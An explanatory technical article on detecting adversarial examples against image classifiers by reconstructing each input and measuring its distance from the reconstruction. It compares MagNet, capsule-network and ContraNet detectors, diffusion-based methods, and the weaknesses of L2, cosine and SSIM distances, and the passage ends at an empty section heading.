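# Learned and fixed distance metrics for detecting adversarial examples by reconstruction

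## How reconstruction reveals an adversarial input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and add a separate detector. The detector rebuilds each incoming image with a second model, trained on ordinary images, and flags the image if it differs too much from its reconstruction. How well this works depends on how the difference is measured, which can be with a fixed formula applied to the pixels or with a network trained to compare images.

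### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

*What You See is Not What the Network Infers* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a traffic sign about vehicles over 3.5 tonnes. A classifier labels the clean photograph correctly, but after a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice, it labels the sign "speed limit 80 km/h".

Such attacks can also work on physical objects. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier misidentified it as the sign they had chosen in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving vehicle. Commercial systems have proved harder to fool. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried 30 combinations of attack, sign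 and vehicle on four production car models, and 28 had no effect. Stickers are also plainly visible, but reconstruction detectors are mostly tested against attackers who edit the digital image directly and must keep the edit very small.

How small is a matter of convention. Researchers fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change that the attacker may make, and the commonest version limits every colour value in the image separately. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, this "L-infinity" budget requires

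max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

where i runs over all the colour values. For small images the usual ε is 8/255. Colour values lie on a scale from 0 to 255, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128, a shift of about 3% of the scale. But all of the values may shift at once, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of attack-resistant classifiers, adopted attack budgets of 8/255 for small images and 4/255 for the larger ImageNet photographs. These budgets are meant to be too small to change an image's true label. The 8/255 budget is still the default in work such as *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026). But Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated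 that about 10% of the images attacked at this budget no longer fit their original label, and that people score only about 90% on them. More important for detectors, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that standard attacks at 8/255 alter images so heavily that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. A high detection rate at this budget is therefore weaker evidence for an elaborate detector than it seems.

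An alternative to detection is to build a classifier that labels attacked images correctly. Researchers have tried this mainly by adding attacked images to the training data, with modest results so far. The best model of Bartoldson and colleagues classified 74% of attacked images correctly. The robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026) reach 27–64% on attacked images and 82–94% on clean ones, compared with 99.44% on clean images for an ordinary classifier. A detector doesn't require retraining the classifier, but it sometimes rejects a clean image.

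Most of the measurements come from three collections of small images. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, contains photographs of road signs in 43 classes. Results on MNIST generalise poorly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) found that some defences made attacks slightly harder on MNIST but had no visible effect on CIFAR-10.

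### The detector, step by step

Suppose an image x arrives. The classifier gives it a label, C(x). A second model, the reconstructor, then produces its own version of the image, R(x). In MagNet, the detector that Meng and Chen (2017) proposed in *MagNet*, this second model is an autoencoder, a network that encodes an image in an internal representation and decodes it again. In ContraNet, the detector of Yang and colleagues, the reconstructor also receives the label that the classifier has just predicted. Next comes the detection score,

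s(x) = d(x, R(x))

where d is some measure of the distance between two images. If s(x) exceeds a threshold t, the detector rejects the image. Otherwise the classifier's label stands.

The threshold comes from clean images. The designer runs a held-out set of them through the detector, decides what share it may wrongly reject, and takes the lowest t that respects this limit. With a limit of 5%, t sits at the score that 95% of the clean images do not exceed. Meng and Chen allowed each detector 0.1% on MNIST, and 0.5% for the reconstruction-based one on CIFAR-10; Yang and colleagues use 5% as their main setting, which on the CIFAR-10 test set would mean rejecting about 500 of 10,000 good images. Nothing in this procedure requires an example of an attack, so the designer need not guess which attack will come. (ContraNet gives up part of that advantage, because its designers did include attacked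 images when they trained the network that compares input and reconstruction.)

The score is useful only if the reconstructor returns clean images nearly unchanged and changes adversarial ones in a way that increases d. Meng and Chen reason that training an autoencoder on clean images fits it to the features those images share, so it should reproduce a new image from the same source with little loss and alter an image from any other source.

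Clean images need low scores and adversarial images need high ones, and these two conditions conflict. A reconstructor that copied every input exactly would meet the first condition but fail the second, because every score would be zero. One that turned every input into the same average picture would produce large scores everywhere, and the threshold, which is based on the clean scores, would rise with them. Detection therefore depends on whether an adversarial image scores higher than nearly all clean images, including those the reconstructor handles badly, rather than on the absolute size of its score.

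The second condition is harder to meet, as the traffic sign example shows. Given the altered photograph, a plain autoencoder will probably return something close to the original sign. The difference between input and reconstruction then contains a trace of the attack about as faint as the perturbation itself, mixed with the blur the autoencoder adds to any image. A reconstructor that also receives the wrong label, "speed limit 80 km/h", can instead produce features of a speed-limit sign. A person would see that mismatch at once, but whether the detector catches it still depends on the distance metric d.

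### Measuring a detector

The invented scores below are for ten images, five clean and five altered by an attacker. One attack failed, so the classifier still labels image 3 correctly. The detector's threshold is 0.25.

| Image | Kind | Classifier's label | Score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | right | 0.10 | no |
| 2 | clean | right | 0.14 | no |
| 3 | attacked | right | 0.16 | no |
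| 4 | clean | right | 0.18 | no |
| 5 | attacked | wrong | 0.20 | no |
| 6 | clean | right | 0.22 | no |
| 7 | attacked | wrong | 0.30 | yes |
| 8 | clean | right | 0.35 | yes |
| 9 | attacked | wrong | 0.40 | yes |
| 10 | attacked | wrong | 0.55 | yes |

The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags. Four images fool the classifier and the detector catches three of them, which makes 75%. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake, here one in five, or 20%. (Usage varies. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *MixDefense*, call the clean images "positive", which swaps the meaning of the terms.)

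A detector's true positive rate means little without its false positive rate, and vice versa. Carlini and Wagner tested one type of detector on CIFAR-10 and found that it could catch 70% of attacks, but only at a false positive rate of 40%. Changing the threshold moves both rates in the same direction. In the table, raising it to 0.38 removes the false alarm but cuts the true positive rate from 75% to 50%. Lowering it to 0.19 catches all four adversarial images but also flags 40% of the clean ones. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds.

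The area under that curve, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The table has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the adversarial image scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.85. Uninformative scores would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

AUC is useful for comparing distances because it needs no threshold, but it averages over many thresholds that nobody would use. ContraNet's AUC on CIFAR-10 is between 0.975 and 0.981 for four different attacks. But for one of them, the widely used PGD attack, the true positive rate falls from 92.6% to about 83.6% when Yang and colleagues lower the false positive limit from 5% to 3%. If false alarms must be rare, the most relevant part of the ROC curve is its left edge, where the false positive rate is low.

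Robust accuracy describes classifier and detector together. It is the share of attacked inputs that either fail to fool the classifier or trigger the alarm:

robust accuracy = 1 − (attacks that fool the classifier and pass the detector) / (all attacks)

In the table, only the attack on image 5 both fools the classifier and evades the detector, so robust accuracy is 80%. This is higher than the true positive rate because the failed attack on image 3 counts as a success for the defence. A detector that rejected every image would score 100%, so robust accuracy should be reported with the false positive rate. RobustBench also uses the term differently, since it has no detector and counts only a correct label as a success.

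### What the attacker knows

Each of these numbers depends on the attack behind it. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review of the field, separate what the attacker knows about the classifier from what the attacker knows about the detector. Many papers run the two together, and the vocabulary has suffered. An attacker who knows everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector is "white-box" in the ContraNet paper, "blackbox" in the MagNet paper and "zero-knowledge" in Carlini and Wagner. A plainer name is a detector-unaware attack. An adaptive attack knows both the classifier and the detector and targets both. (There are cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the type of detector but not its trained parameters.)

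The difference is easy to state in terms of what each attacker looks for. The detector-unaware attacker wants any image x′ within the budget that the classifier gets wrong. There are usually a great many, and the attack stops at one of them without regard to its detection score. The adaptive attacker wants an x′ that meets the same demands and also satisfies

d(x′, R(x′)) ≤ t

A detector-unaware test measures whether the images produced by one attack have high scores. Security depends on whether low-scoring adversarial images exist and whether an attacker can find them, and the test provides little evidence about either. A detector that misses attacks not aimed at it will not stop better ones, so passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. Even a strong adaptive attack gives no guarantee, because it yields only an upper bound on robust accuracy, which a later attack may lower.

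A detector that works well against an attacker who doesn't know about it can fail completely against one who does. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt a detector that was a second neural network, trained to tell clean images from attacked ones. On MNIST, it detected attacks with 98% accuracy when the attacker did not know about it. When the attacker did know, every attack succeeded, though the attacks needed about 10% more distortion.

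Unlike that detector, ContraNet uses reconstruction, but adaptive attacks still weaken it. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false positive limit, Yang and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 90.58% for ContraNet under the detector-unaware PGD attack. An adaptive attack lowered it to 63.7%, and to 38.1% when the attack concentrated on the network that compares the input with its reconstruction. Trapdoor, a rival method that plants decoys in the classifier, fell from 58.55% to 0%. ContraNet held up better, but nobody could have predicted the size of either drop from the detector-unaware results. In the related task of detecting AI-generated images, *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that imperceptible changes can increase the distance between an image and its reconstruction enough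 to make such a detector useless.

### The choice of distance

Once the classifier, reconstructor, threshold rule and attack are settled, the distance d still has to be chosen, and published designs differ. Meng and Chen compared pixels directly, using the L1 and L2 norms (built from the absolute and squared differences between pixels), and found that a pair of such detectors was enough for their purposes. Four years later, Yang and colleagues wrote in *MixDefense* that such norms and cosine similarity often gave suboptimal detection. They instead used a triplet network, which learns a distance from matching and mismatching examples. A learned distance might detect a changed sign where a pixel formula mostly measures blur, but it also adds another neural network that adversarial examples might fool.

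## What the reconstruction is made from

A distance metric can only measure differences that the reconstructor produces. As the traffic sign example showed, these differences are faint traces of the attack if the reconstructor works from the image alone. If it also receives the classifier's wrong label, the reconstruction can show a different object.

### Rebuilding from the image alone

MagNet works from the image alone. Meng and Chen assume that natural images occupy a thin region, or "manifold", in the space of all possible images. (Nearly every random grid of 28 by 28 grey values looks like static, and very few look like a digit.) An adversarial image should lie slightly off this manifold, and the autoencoder should return something closer to it. The reconstruction error

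E(x) = ‖x − R(x)‖ₚ

then serves as an estimate of how far the input lies from the manifold. The L2 version (p = 2) gives more weight to large individual differences than the L1 version (p = 1). Meng and Chen use both on MNIST, but only L1 on CIFAR-10.

The autoencoders are very small. The one for CIFAR-10 has three convolutional layers and never shrinks the image, so nothing in its structure stops it from copying its input. Meng and Chen discourage copying by adding faint random noise to the training images, with a standard deviation of about 6/255, and training the network to return the clean versions. The network therefore learns to remove noise, and the detector depends on adversarial perturbations being enough like noise for the network to remove them too.

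A little algebra gives the size of the signal. Write the attacked image as x′ = x + δ, where δ is the perturbation. Then

x′ − R(x′) = [x − R(x)] + δ − [R(x′) − R(x)]

The first bracket is the autoencoder's error on the clean image. If the autoencoder removes the perturbation completely, R(x′) equals R(x), and the attack adds δ to that error. If it copies the perturbation, the last bracket equals δ and the attack adds nothing. The autoencoder's output might also change in a way that adds more than δ, but its training doesn't encourage that. So even perfect removal adds only δ to the error, and the attacker deliberately keeps δ small.

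MagNet also has a "reformer", which makes its published results harder to interpret. When no detector flags an image, the classifier labels the reconstruction instead of the original, because the autoencoder may have removed the perturbation. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) says the detector is meant to filter out large perturbations and the reformer to correct the small ones that the detector misses.

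The original tests measure both parts together, with a robust accuracy that depends on the label of the reconstruction, not that of the original image. Meng and Chen's defence scored above 99% on MNIST for nine of ten attack settings and 92.0% for the tenth, and between 76.3% and 100% on CIFAR-10. None of the attacks took the defence into account. Accuracy on clean images fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. The false-alarm limits on CIFAR-10 add up to only 2.5%, so part of the loss there probably comes from reconstructions that are not good enough for the classifier to label correctly.

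One pattern in the CIFAR-10 results also fits the algebra. Against one iterative attack with an L2 budget, MagNet scored 83.3% when the budget was 0.5 but only 76.3% when it was 0.25. Without a defence, the classifier's accuracy was lower at the larger budget (6.6%) than at the smaller one (18.4%). The smaller perturbation was harder for MagNet to detect because it left less residue.

Meng and Chen knew about this weakness. On CIFAR-10 they added two detectors that compare the classifier's outputs for x and R(x) rather than the pixels. If P and Q are the two sets of class probabilities, and M is their average, the score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

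JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Classifiers tend to be so confident that P and Q look alike even when the underlying scores have changed, and so Meng and Chen first divide the scores by a "temperature" of 10 or 40. Suppose that, with two classes, the raw scores are 20 and 5 for the input but 12 and 5 for the reconstruction. The probability of the first class is above 99.9% in both cases. At a temperature of 10, it is 82% for the input and 67% for the reconstruction, and the difference becomes visible. MagNet is often the standard example of detection by pixel error, but on the harder of its two datasets it already relied partly on a trained network to make the comparison.

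In the ContraNet paper, Yang and colleagues re-tested MagNet and reported its detection rate separately. At a 5% false positive limit, MagNet detected every PGD attack on MNIST, 76.7% on CIFAR-10 and 44.3% on the GTSRB traffic signs. Meng and Chen had not designed an autoencoder for traffic signs, so some of the drop from CIFAR-10 to GTSRB may reflect poor tuning.

### Rebuilding from the predicted class

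In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) proposed rebuilding the image from the class the network predicted. Their detector uses a capsule network, which differs from the usual image classifier in that its neurons work in groups called capsules. Each capsule outputs a vector instead of a single number. The last layer has one capsule per class, whose vector encodes both whether an object of that class is present and what that object looks like, such as how thick a digit's strokes are. The numbers that describe the appearance are called "pose parameters".

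For a handwritten digit, then, the network produces ten vectors, and the strongest one determines the label. The detector sets the other nine to zero and passes the result to a decoder, a plain network with two hidden layers of 512 and 1,024 units, which turns it into an image. The detection score is the L2 distance

d(x) = ‖x − r(v)‖₂

where v is the winning capsule's vector and r is the decoder. The decoder learns by minimising this same distance on clean images, using the capsule of the correct class. Everything in the reconstruction has to pass through the vector for one class. In an example from Frosst and colleagues, an attack makes the network read a 6 and a 9 as a 1, and both reconstructions look more like a 1 than the inputs do. The results are not always so tidy, and some attacked digits produce reconstructions that resemble no digit at all. Either way, they are a poor match for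 the input.

A capsule detector needs no separate generative model, because the decoder reconstructs the input from what the classifier has already computed. But the classifier and decoder have to be trained together, so the detector can't be added to an existing classifier, as MagNet can.

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, tested the idea more thoroughly. Besides MNIST, they used Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers). They also built two ordinary convolutional networks with the same number of parameters as the capsule network. One divides its last hidden layer into one group per class and passes only the winning group to its decoder, while the other passes the whole layer. All three networks use the L2 distance with a threshold at the 95th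 percentile of clean scores, so comparing the two ordinary networks comes close to isolating the effect of what the decoder receives.

The table gives the "undetected rate" that Qin and colleagues measured, which is the share of all attacked images that both received the attacker's chosen label and passed the detector. The attacks did not take the detector into account. PGD had a large budget, about 77/255 on MNIST and 26/255 on the other two datasets. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no such fixed budget and searches for a very small change that works.

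| Dataset | Attack | Capsule network | Ordinary network, winning class only | Ordinary network, whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 2% | 8% | 47% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD | 10% | 28% | 19% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 26% | 37% | 81% |
| SVHN | PGD | 46% | 90% | 86% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 90% | 93% | 94% |

Restricting the decoder to the winning class helped most against the Carlini-Wagner attack on the two greyscale datasets. With the same distance and the same kind of network, it cut the undetected rate from 47% to 8% on MNIST and from 81% to 37% on Fashion-MNIST. It brought no such benefit against PGD, where the restricted network did slightly worse on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. A likely reason is that PGD makes large changes, which leave a substantial residue in any reconstruction, while the Carlini-Wagner attack leaves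 so little that the detector depends on the change of class.

Part of the capsule network's advantage is that attacks on it succeed less often. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD produced the target label on only 55% of images for the capsule network, against 98% for the ordinary network with the unrestricted decoder. The two detectors caught almost the same share of the successful attacks, 82% and 81%. On SVHN the capsule detector was better, but it caught only 45% of the successful PGD attacks.

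Rebuilding by class also helped when there was no attacker. Qin and colleagues tested digits with reduced contrast. The ordinary network mislabelled 73.4% of them, and the detector with the unrestricted decoder missed two-thirds of these errors. The capsule network mislabelled 92.0%, but its detector caught all of the errors.

All three detectors got worse from MNIST to Fashion-MNIST to SVHN, and both papers attribute the method's limits to the L2 distance. Frosst and colleagues warn that two CIFAR-10 or ImageNet images may have similar content and still be far apart in L2. Qin and colleagues later tested a deeper decoder on CIFAR-10, where reconstructing by class again helped, this time against an attack that targeted the detector. But they describe L2 as a less meaningful proxy for visual similarity on colour images such as SVHN, and suggest using a better similarity metric for complex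 images.

They also point out a problem that a better distance would not solve. The decoder has to rebuild the whole image from the vector for one class, but a typical ImageNet photograph also contains a background and other objects. The vector for "dog" is unlikely to encode the sofa behind the dog. The reconstruction would then be wrong for much of the image even when the label is right, which would raise the scores of clean images.

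### ContraNet's encoder and generator

ContraNet deals with the background problem by taking the content from the label and the rest from the image. Earlier conditional image generators normally start from random numbers instead of an input image. In *MixDefense*, which contains the first version of ContraNet, Yang and colleagues give the example of a red bird in a blue sky. Given the label "bird", such a generator might return a yellow bird on a green tree, which would match the label but still be a large distance from the input.

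They therefore put an encoder E in front of the generator G. The encoder reduces the image to a vector z, which should preserve low-level features such as colour and texture. The generator combines z with the predicted label:

R(x) = G(E(x), C(x))

The label enters through conditional batch normalisation. An ordinary batch normalisation layer rescales the signals inside a network to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies them by a learned factor γ and adds a learned offset β. In the conditional version each class y has its own values,

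h → γ_y · (h − mean) / (standard deviation) + β_y

so that the same incoming signal h leads to different results for "stop" and "yield". These layers occur throughout the generator. A label that entered only at the first layer could fade out before the last, whereas here it affects every stage of the drawing. The designers treat z in a similar way, cutting it into slices and feeding them in at different depths.

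Giving the generator a label doesn't ensure that it will use it. If z contained a complete description of the image, the generator could copy the input and ignore the label, and the detector would fail. What prevents this is the training objective. In the 2022 version, Yang and colleagues first train the encoder and generator on clean images with their correct labels, minimising the sum of four losses:

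L = L_KL + L₂ + L_SSIM + L_G

L_KL acts on the encoder. For each image, the encoder gives every component of z a mean μ and a variance σ², and the loss measures how far these depart from a standard bell curve:

L_KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The KL term is zero only if μ = 0 and σ² = 1 throughout, in which case z is pure noise and carries no information about the image. If z carries any information, the term is positive and adds to the loss.

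L₂ and L_SSIM have the opposite effect, because z must carry some information to lower them. Both compare the input with its reconstruction. L₂ uses squared pixel differences, and L_SSIM uses SSIM (structural similarity), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. The label already gives the object's class, so the most efficient use of z is to encode what the label leaves open, such as the colour of the sky. The losses favour this division but do not guarantee it.

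L_G is the adversarial loss, in a sense that has nothing to do with adversarial examples. A further network, the discriminator D, trains alongside the generator and learns to give high scores to real images and low scores to generated ones, taking the label into account. Its own loss is

L_D = max(0, 1 − D(x, y)) + max(0, 1 + D(R(x), y))

where y is the correct label, and the generator's is

L_G = max(0, 1 − D(R(x), y))

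The generator can therefore lower its loss by producing images that the discriminator classifies as real members of the class. This matters because squared error alone encourages blur. When several images are compatible with the same z and label, their average has the lowest expected squared error.

The *MixDefense* version stops at this point. Its generator never encounters a wrong label in training, and Yang and colleagues expect an unfamiliar combination of image and label to produce an unfaithful reconstruction. The later version adds an auxiliary discriminator to make this more dependable. It receives the difference image x − R(x), which is the same kind of residue that MagNet measures, but here a network learns to interpret it. For every training image there are two of these, one from a reconstruction with the correct label and one from a reconstruction with a wrong label. The auxiliary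 discriminator A learns to score the first above 1 and the second below −1:

L_A = max(0, 1 − A(x − R_right(x), y)) + max(0, 1 + A(x − R_wrong(x), y))

Yang and colleagues first train this discriminator while keeping the encoder and generator fixed. They then freeze it and fine-tune the encoder and generator, adding L_A as a fifth loss. They say this is meant to bring correctly labelled reconstructions closer to the input. Since the loss has two halves, it should also keep wrongly labelled reconstructions recognisably different. Both discriminators are used only in training.

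Two of the five losses are fixed distances. Yang and colleagues reject such measures for the final comparison, yet in *MixDefense* itself they train the generator with L2 and SSIM. The two positions are compatible. During training the label is correct, and a close pixel match is what the designers want. A noisy measure can still guide training, because its errors partly average out over tens of thousands of images. At test time the detector has to judge one image by one number, and a clean image with a blurry reconstruction can easily score worse than an attacked one. (The 2022 version even keeps SSIM as a secondary check, next to a trained similarity model.)

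The training losses still affect which reconstruction errors the final comparison has to handle. A generator trained with L2 and SSIM losses will reproduce large areas of colour well but may neglect small details, since these contribute little to either loss. The distance metric therefore has to tolerate missing detail in clean images and still respond to a changed object.

### Diffusion models as reconstructors

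Since about 2022, diffusion models have become the usual choice for rebuilding attacked images, mostly to clean them before classification. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images step by step. To rebuild an input, the defender adds a moderate amount of noise, enough to mask the perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) notes that this noise often destroys meaningful detail too, which lowers accuracy on clean images. Some methods therefore guide the result back towards the input.

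Diffusion reconstructions can also provide a detection score. *DiffDefense* (2023) reports that clean images have much smaller reconstruction errors than attacked ones after the same number of steps, with an AUC of at least 0.99 for five attacks, including PGD. *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (2024) replaces the distance with a classifier. The detector turns the image into noise and back, then the classifier predicts whether the result came from a clean or an attacked image. Training the classifier requires examples of attacks.

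FlowPure replaces diffusion with a related method, flow matching. One version trains on pairs of attacked and clean images and learns the direction and size of the step from the attacked image to the clean one. For detection, Collaert and colleagues use the squared length of the step the model predicts for an input. Since the correct step for an attacked image is −δ, where δ is the perturbation, this score in effect estimates the perturbation's size. This score detected PGD attacks almost perfectly when the attacker was unaware of the defence. However, Collaert and colleagues caution that researchers have often overestimated the robustness of diffusion-based cleaning, and their own method loses much of its robustness when the attacker knows about it.

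These reconstructors are far more powerful than MagNet's three-layer autoencoder, but when they work from the image alone, the detection signal is still a residue. A better model makes the residue stand out more by reducing the error on clean images, but even a perfect model would recover no more than the perturbation δ. A diffusion model that also receives the predicted label or a caption can instead produce a reconstruction whose content differs from the input's.

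### Residue and mismatch

A residue grows with the size of the perturbation, which the attacker controls, whereas a mismatch of content depends mainly on how different the true and predicted classes look. The mismatch should be clearest when the perturbation is small, because the input then still looks entirely like its true class. *MixDefense* therefore uses ContraNet only for small perturbations and puts a simple noise detector in front of it for large ones.

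Ordinary classification errors involve no perturbation, so they can be used to check that ContraNet responds to content. Yang and colleagues combined it with a classifier that had trained on attacked images and labelled 85.28% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. They counted a decision as right if the detector accepted a correctly labelled image or rejected a mislabelled one, and the combination reached 91.73%. To gain that much, the detector must have rejected at least about 44% of the classifier's mistakes, and more if it also rejected any correctly labelled images. Some of these mislabelled images may have been hard to reconstruct under any label, but a detector that responded only to traces of tampering would not be expected to reject them.

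The capsule detectors are a mixed case. Frosst and colleagues found that theirs flagged attacked images whether or not the attack had changed the label. When the label is still correct, the content of the two images matches, so the L2 score must partly reflect the perturbation. Reconstructing by class can produce a content mismatch, but a pixel distance adds it to every other difference between the images.

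A detector that relies on content also has trouble with classes that look alike. Yang and colleagues note that reconstructions of ImageNet's more than one hundred kinds of dog could be very similar, but argue that confusing two breeds does little harm. Confusing speed-limit signs is more harmful, and the signs for 30 and 80 km/h differ by only one digit. The mismatch then covers only a small part of the image, so the detector needs a distance that gives this part more weight than the blur elsewhere.

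## Why L2, cosine similarity and SSIM give a weak signal

L2, cosine similarity and SSIM need no training, take little compute and are easy to inspect. They are weak detection scores because their values often vary more from one clean image to the next than an attack changes them.

The worked examples in this section use invented numbers to show how large this effect can be. Colour values run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, so a perturbation budget of 8/255 is about 0.031.

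### L2 distance

For an input x and its reconstruction R(x), the L2 distance is

‖x − R(x)‖₂ = √( Σ (xᵢ − R(x)ᵢ)² )

where the sum runs over all colour values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. If an attacker shifts every one by the full 8/255, the perturbation has length

(8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74

Suppose the reconstructor is typically wrong by 0.1 per value on a clean image. The clean score is then 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.54. If the reconstructor removes the perturbation δ completely, the attacked image's score is the length of e + δ, where e is the ordinary reconstruction error:

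‖e + δ‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖δ‖² + 2 e·δ

The last term is zero when e and δ are orthogonal. This is a fair assumption if the attack has nothing to do with the reconstructor's errors, because two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. (The leftover term typically moves the score by about 0.03.) The two lengths then combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle:

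√(5.54² + 1.74²) ≈ 5.81

The score rose by only 0.27, or about 5%, even though the attacker used the whole perturbation budget and the reconstructor removed the entire perturbation.

Whether 0.27 is enough depends on how much clean scores differ among themselves. An aeroplane in a clear sky is easy to rebuild, while a frog among leaves is hard. Suppose clean scores follow a bell curve around 5.54 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and attacked scores follow the same curve around 5.81. Then

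AUC = Φ(0.27 / (1.5 × √2)) ≈ 0.55

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Guessing would give 0.5. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector would catch about 7% of the attacks.

Real attacks change the score even less. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) measured the perturbations from four attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Their average lengths were between 1.03 and 1.19, well below the maximum of 1.74. In the example, a perturbation of length 1.08 would raise the score to 5.65 and give an AUC of 0.52.

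### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two images x and y, treated as vectors, measures how closely their directions agree:

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

A detector can use 1 − cos as its score, where cos is the cosine similarity between the input and its reconstruction. Multiplying every value of an image by the same positive factor leaves this similarity unchanged. A reconstruction half as bright as its input therefore has a cosine similarity of 1, although for an image of length 27.7 the L2 distance would be 13.9. This tolerance is useful if the reconstructor often gets the overall brightness wrong, but it does little to solve the main problem.

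Take the same attack and the same reconstruction error, with an image of length 27.7 (a typical colour value of 0.5). If image, error and perturbation are all orthogonal to one another, the similarities are

clean: 27.7 / √(27.7² + 5.54²) ≈ 0.981

attacked: 27.7² / (√(27.7² + 1.74²) × √(27.7² + 5.54²)) ≈ 0.979

The score 1 − cos rises by about 10%, and so does the squared L2 distance, from 30.7 to 33.7. The match is no coincidence. If u and v are the two images scaled to length 1, then

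‖u − v‖² = 2 (1 − cos(u, v))

so cosine similarity is L2 distance with the overall scale taken out. It has no access to shape or content that L2 lacks.

Cosine similarity also depends on the range used for pixel values. With values between 0 and 1, no image has a negative component, so any two images point in broadly the same direction. Two unrelated images with vector length 27.7 and an average value of 0.45 would have a similarity of 0.81. Rescaling the values to run from −1 to 1 would lower it to 0.05. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) describes earlier work that used the −1 to 1 scale for cosine similarity and switched to 0 to 1 for SSIM. The wider range wouldn't help the detector here, because 1 − cos would still rise by about 10%, with clean and attacked similarities of 0.913 and 0.904.

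### SSIM

SSIM is an attempt to measure what people notice. For a patch of the input and the matching patch of the reconstruction, let μ be the mean brightness of each, σ the standard deviation and σ_xy the covariance. The three terms are

luminance: l = (2 μ_x μ_y + C₁) / (μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)

contrast: c = (2 σ_x σ_y + C₂) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)

structure: s = (σ_xy + C₃) / (σ_x σ_y + C₃)

and SSIM is their product, usually averaged over many patches. Identical patches score 1. The constants prevent division by very small numbers. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) gives the customary choices, which for colour values between 0 and 1 are C₁ = 0.01² = 0.0001, C₂ = 0.03² = 0.0009 and C₃ = C₂/2. With that C₃, the contrast and structure terms merge into

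(2 σ_xy + C₂) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)

Now let an attack add noise with a variance of 0.001 to a patch. Its standard deviation is about 0.032, roughly the usual budget of 8/255. Assume that the reconstructor removes the noise perfectly, that the noise leaves the mean brightness unchanged, and that it is uncorrelated with the patch. If the original patch has variance σ², then

SSIM = (2σ² + 0.0009) / (2σ² + 0.001 + 0.0009)

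This is 0.99 for a textured patch such as leaves, with a variance of 0.04, but 0.66 for a nearly flat patch such as sky, with a variance of 0.0005. Only the image content differs, since the attack and the quality of the reconstruction are the same. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* calls this effect contrast masking, and it is deliberate because people notice noise less on a busy background. It is useful for judging the quality of a compressed photograph, but a detector needs a score that depends more on the attack than on the image content.

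Blur, by contrast, lowers the score substantially. Suppose the reconstructor halves the contrast of the leaves, as a blurry one might. The clean patch then scores 0.80, while the attacked patch with a perfect reconstruction scores 0.99. With the blurry reconstruction, the attack lowers the score only from 0.80 to 0.79.

SSIM is therefore most likely to expose an attack in flat areas, but harmless noise also lowers the score there. If a clean photograph has camera grain with a variance of 0.001 and the reconstructor smooths it away, the calculation is the same and the sky again scores 0.66.

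The luminance term depends on content in a similar way, because it responds to relative changes. If a reconstruction is too light by 0.05, it scores about 0.92 on this term in a dark patch (mean 0.1) and 0.998 in a bright one (mean 0.8). *Image Difference Quantification Using Autoencoder-Based Latent Representations* (2026) lists SSIM's weaknesses as including sensitivity to illumination and local artefacts, and difficulty handling changes of meaning.

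A reconstruction can also count as good by SSIM but not by cosine similarity. *Reconstructing Training Data* compared the two metrics on images recovered from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. A cosine cutoff of 0.75 would have discarded some images that passed an SSIM cutoff of 0.4.

### When the content is wrong

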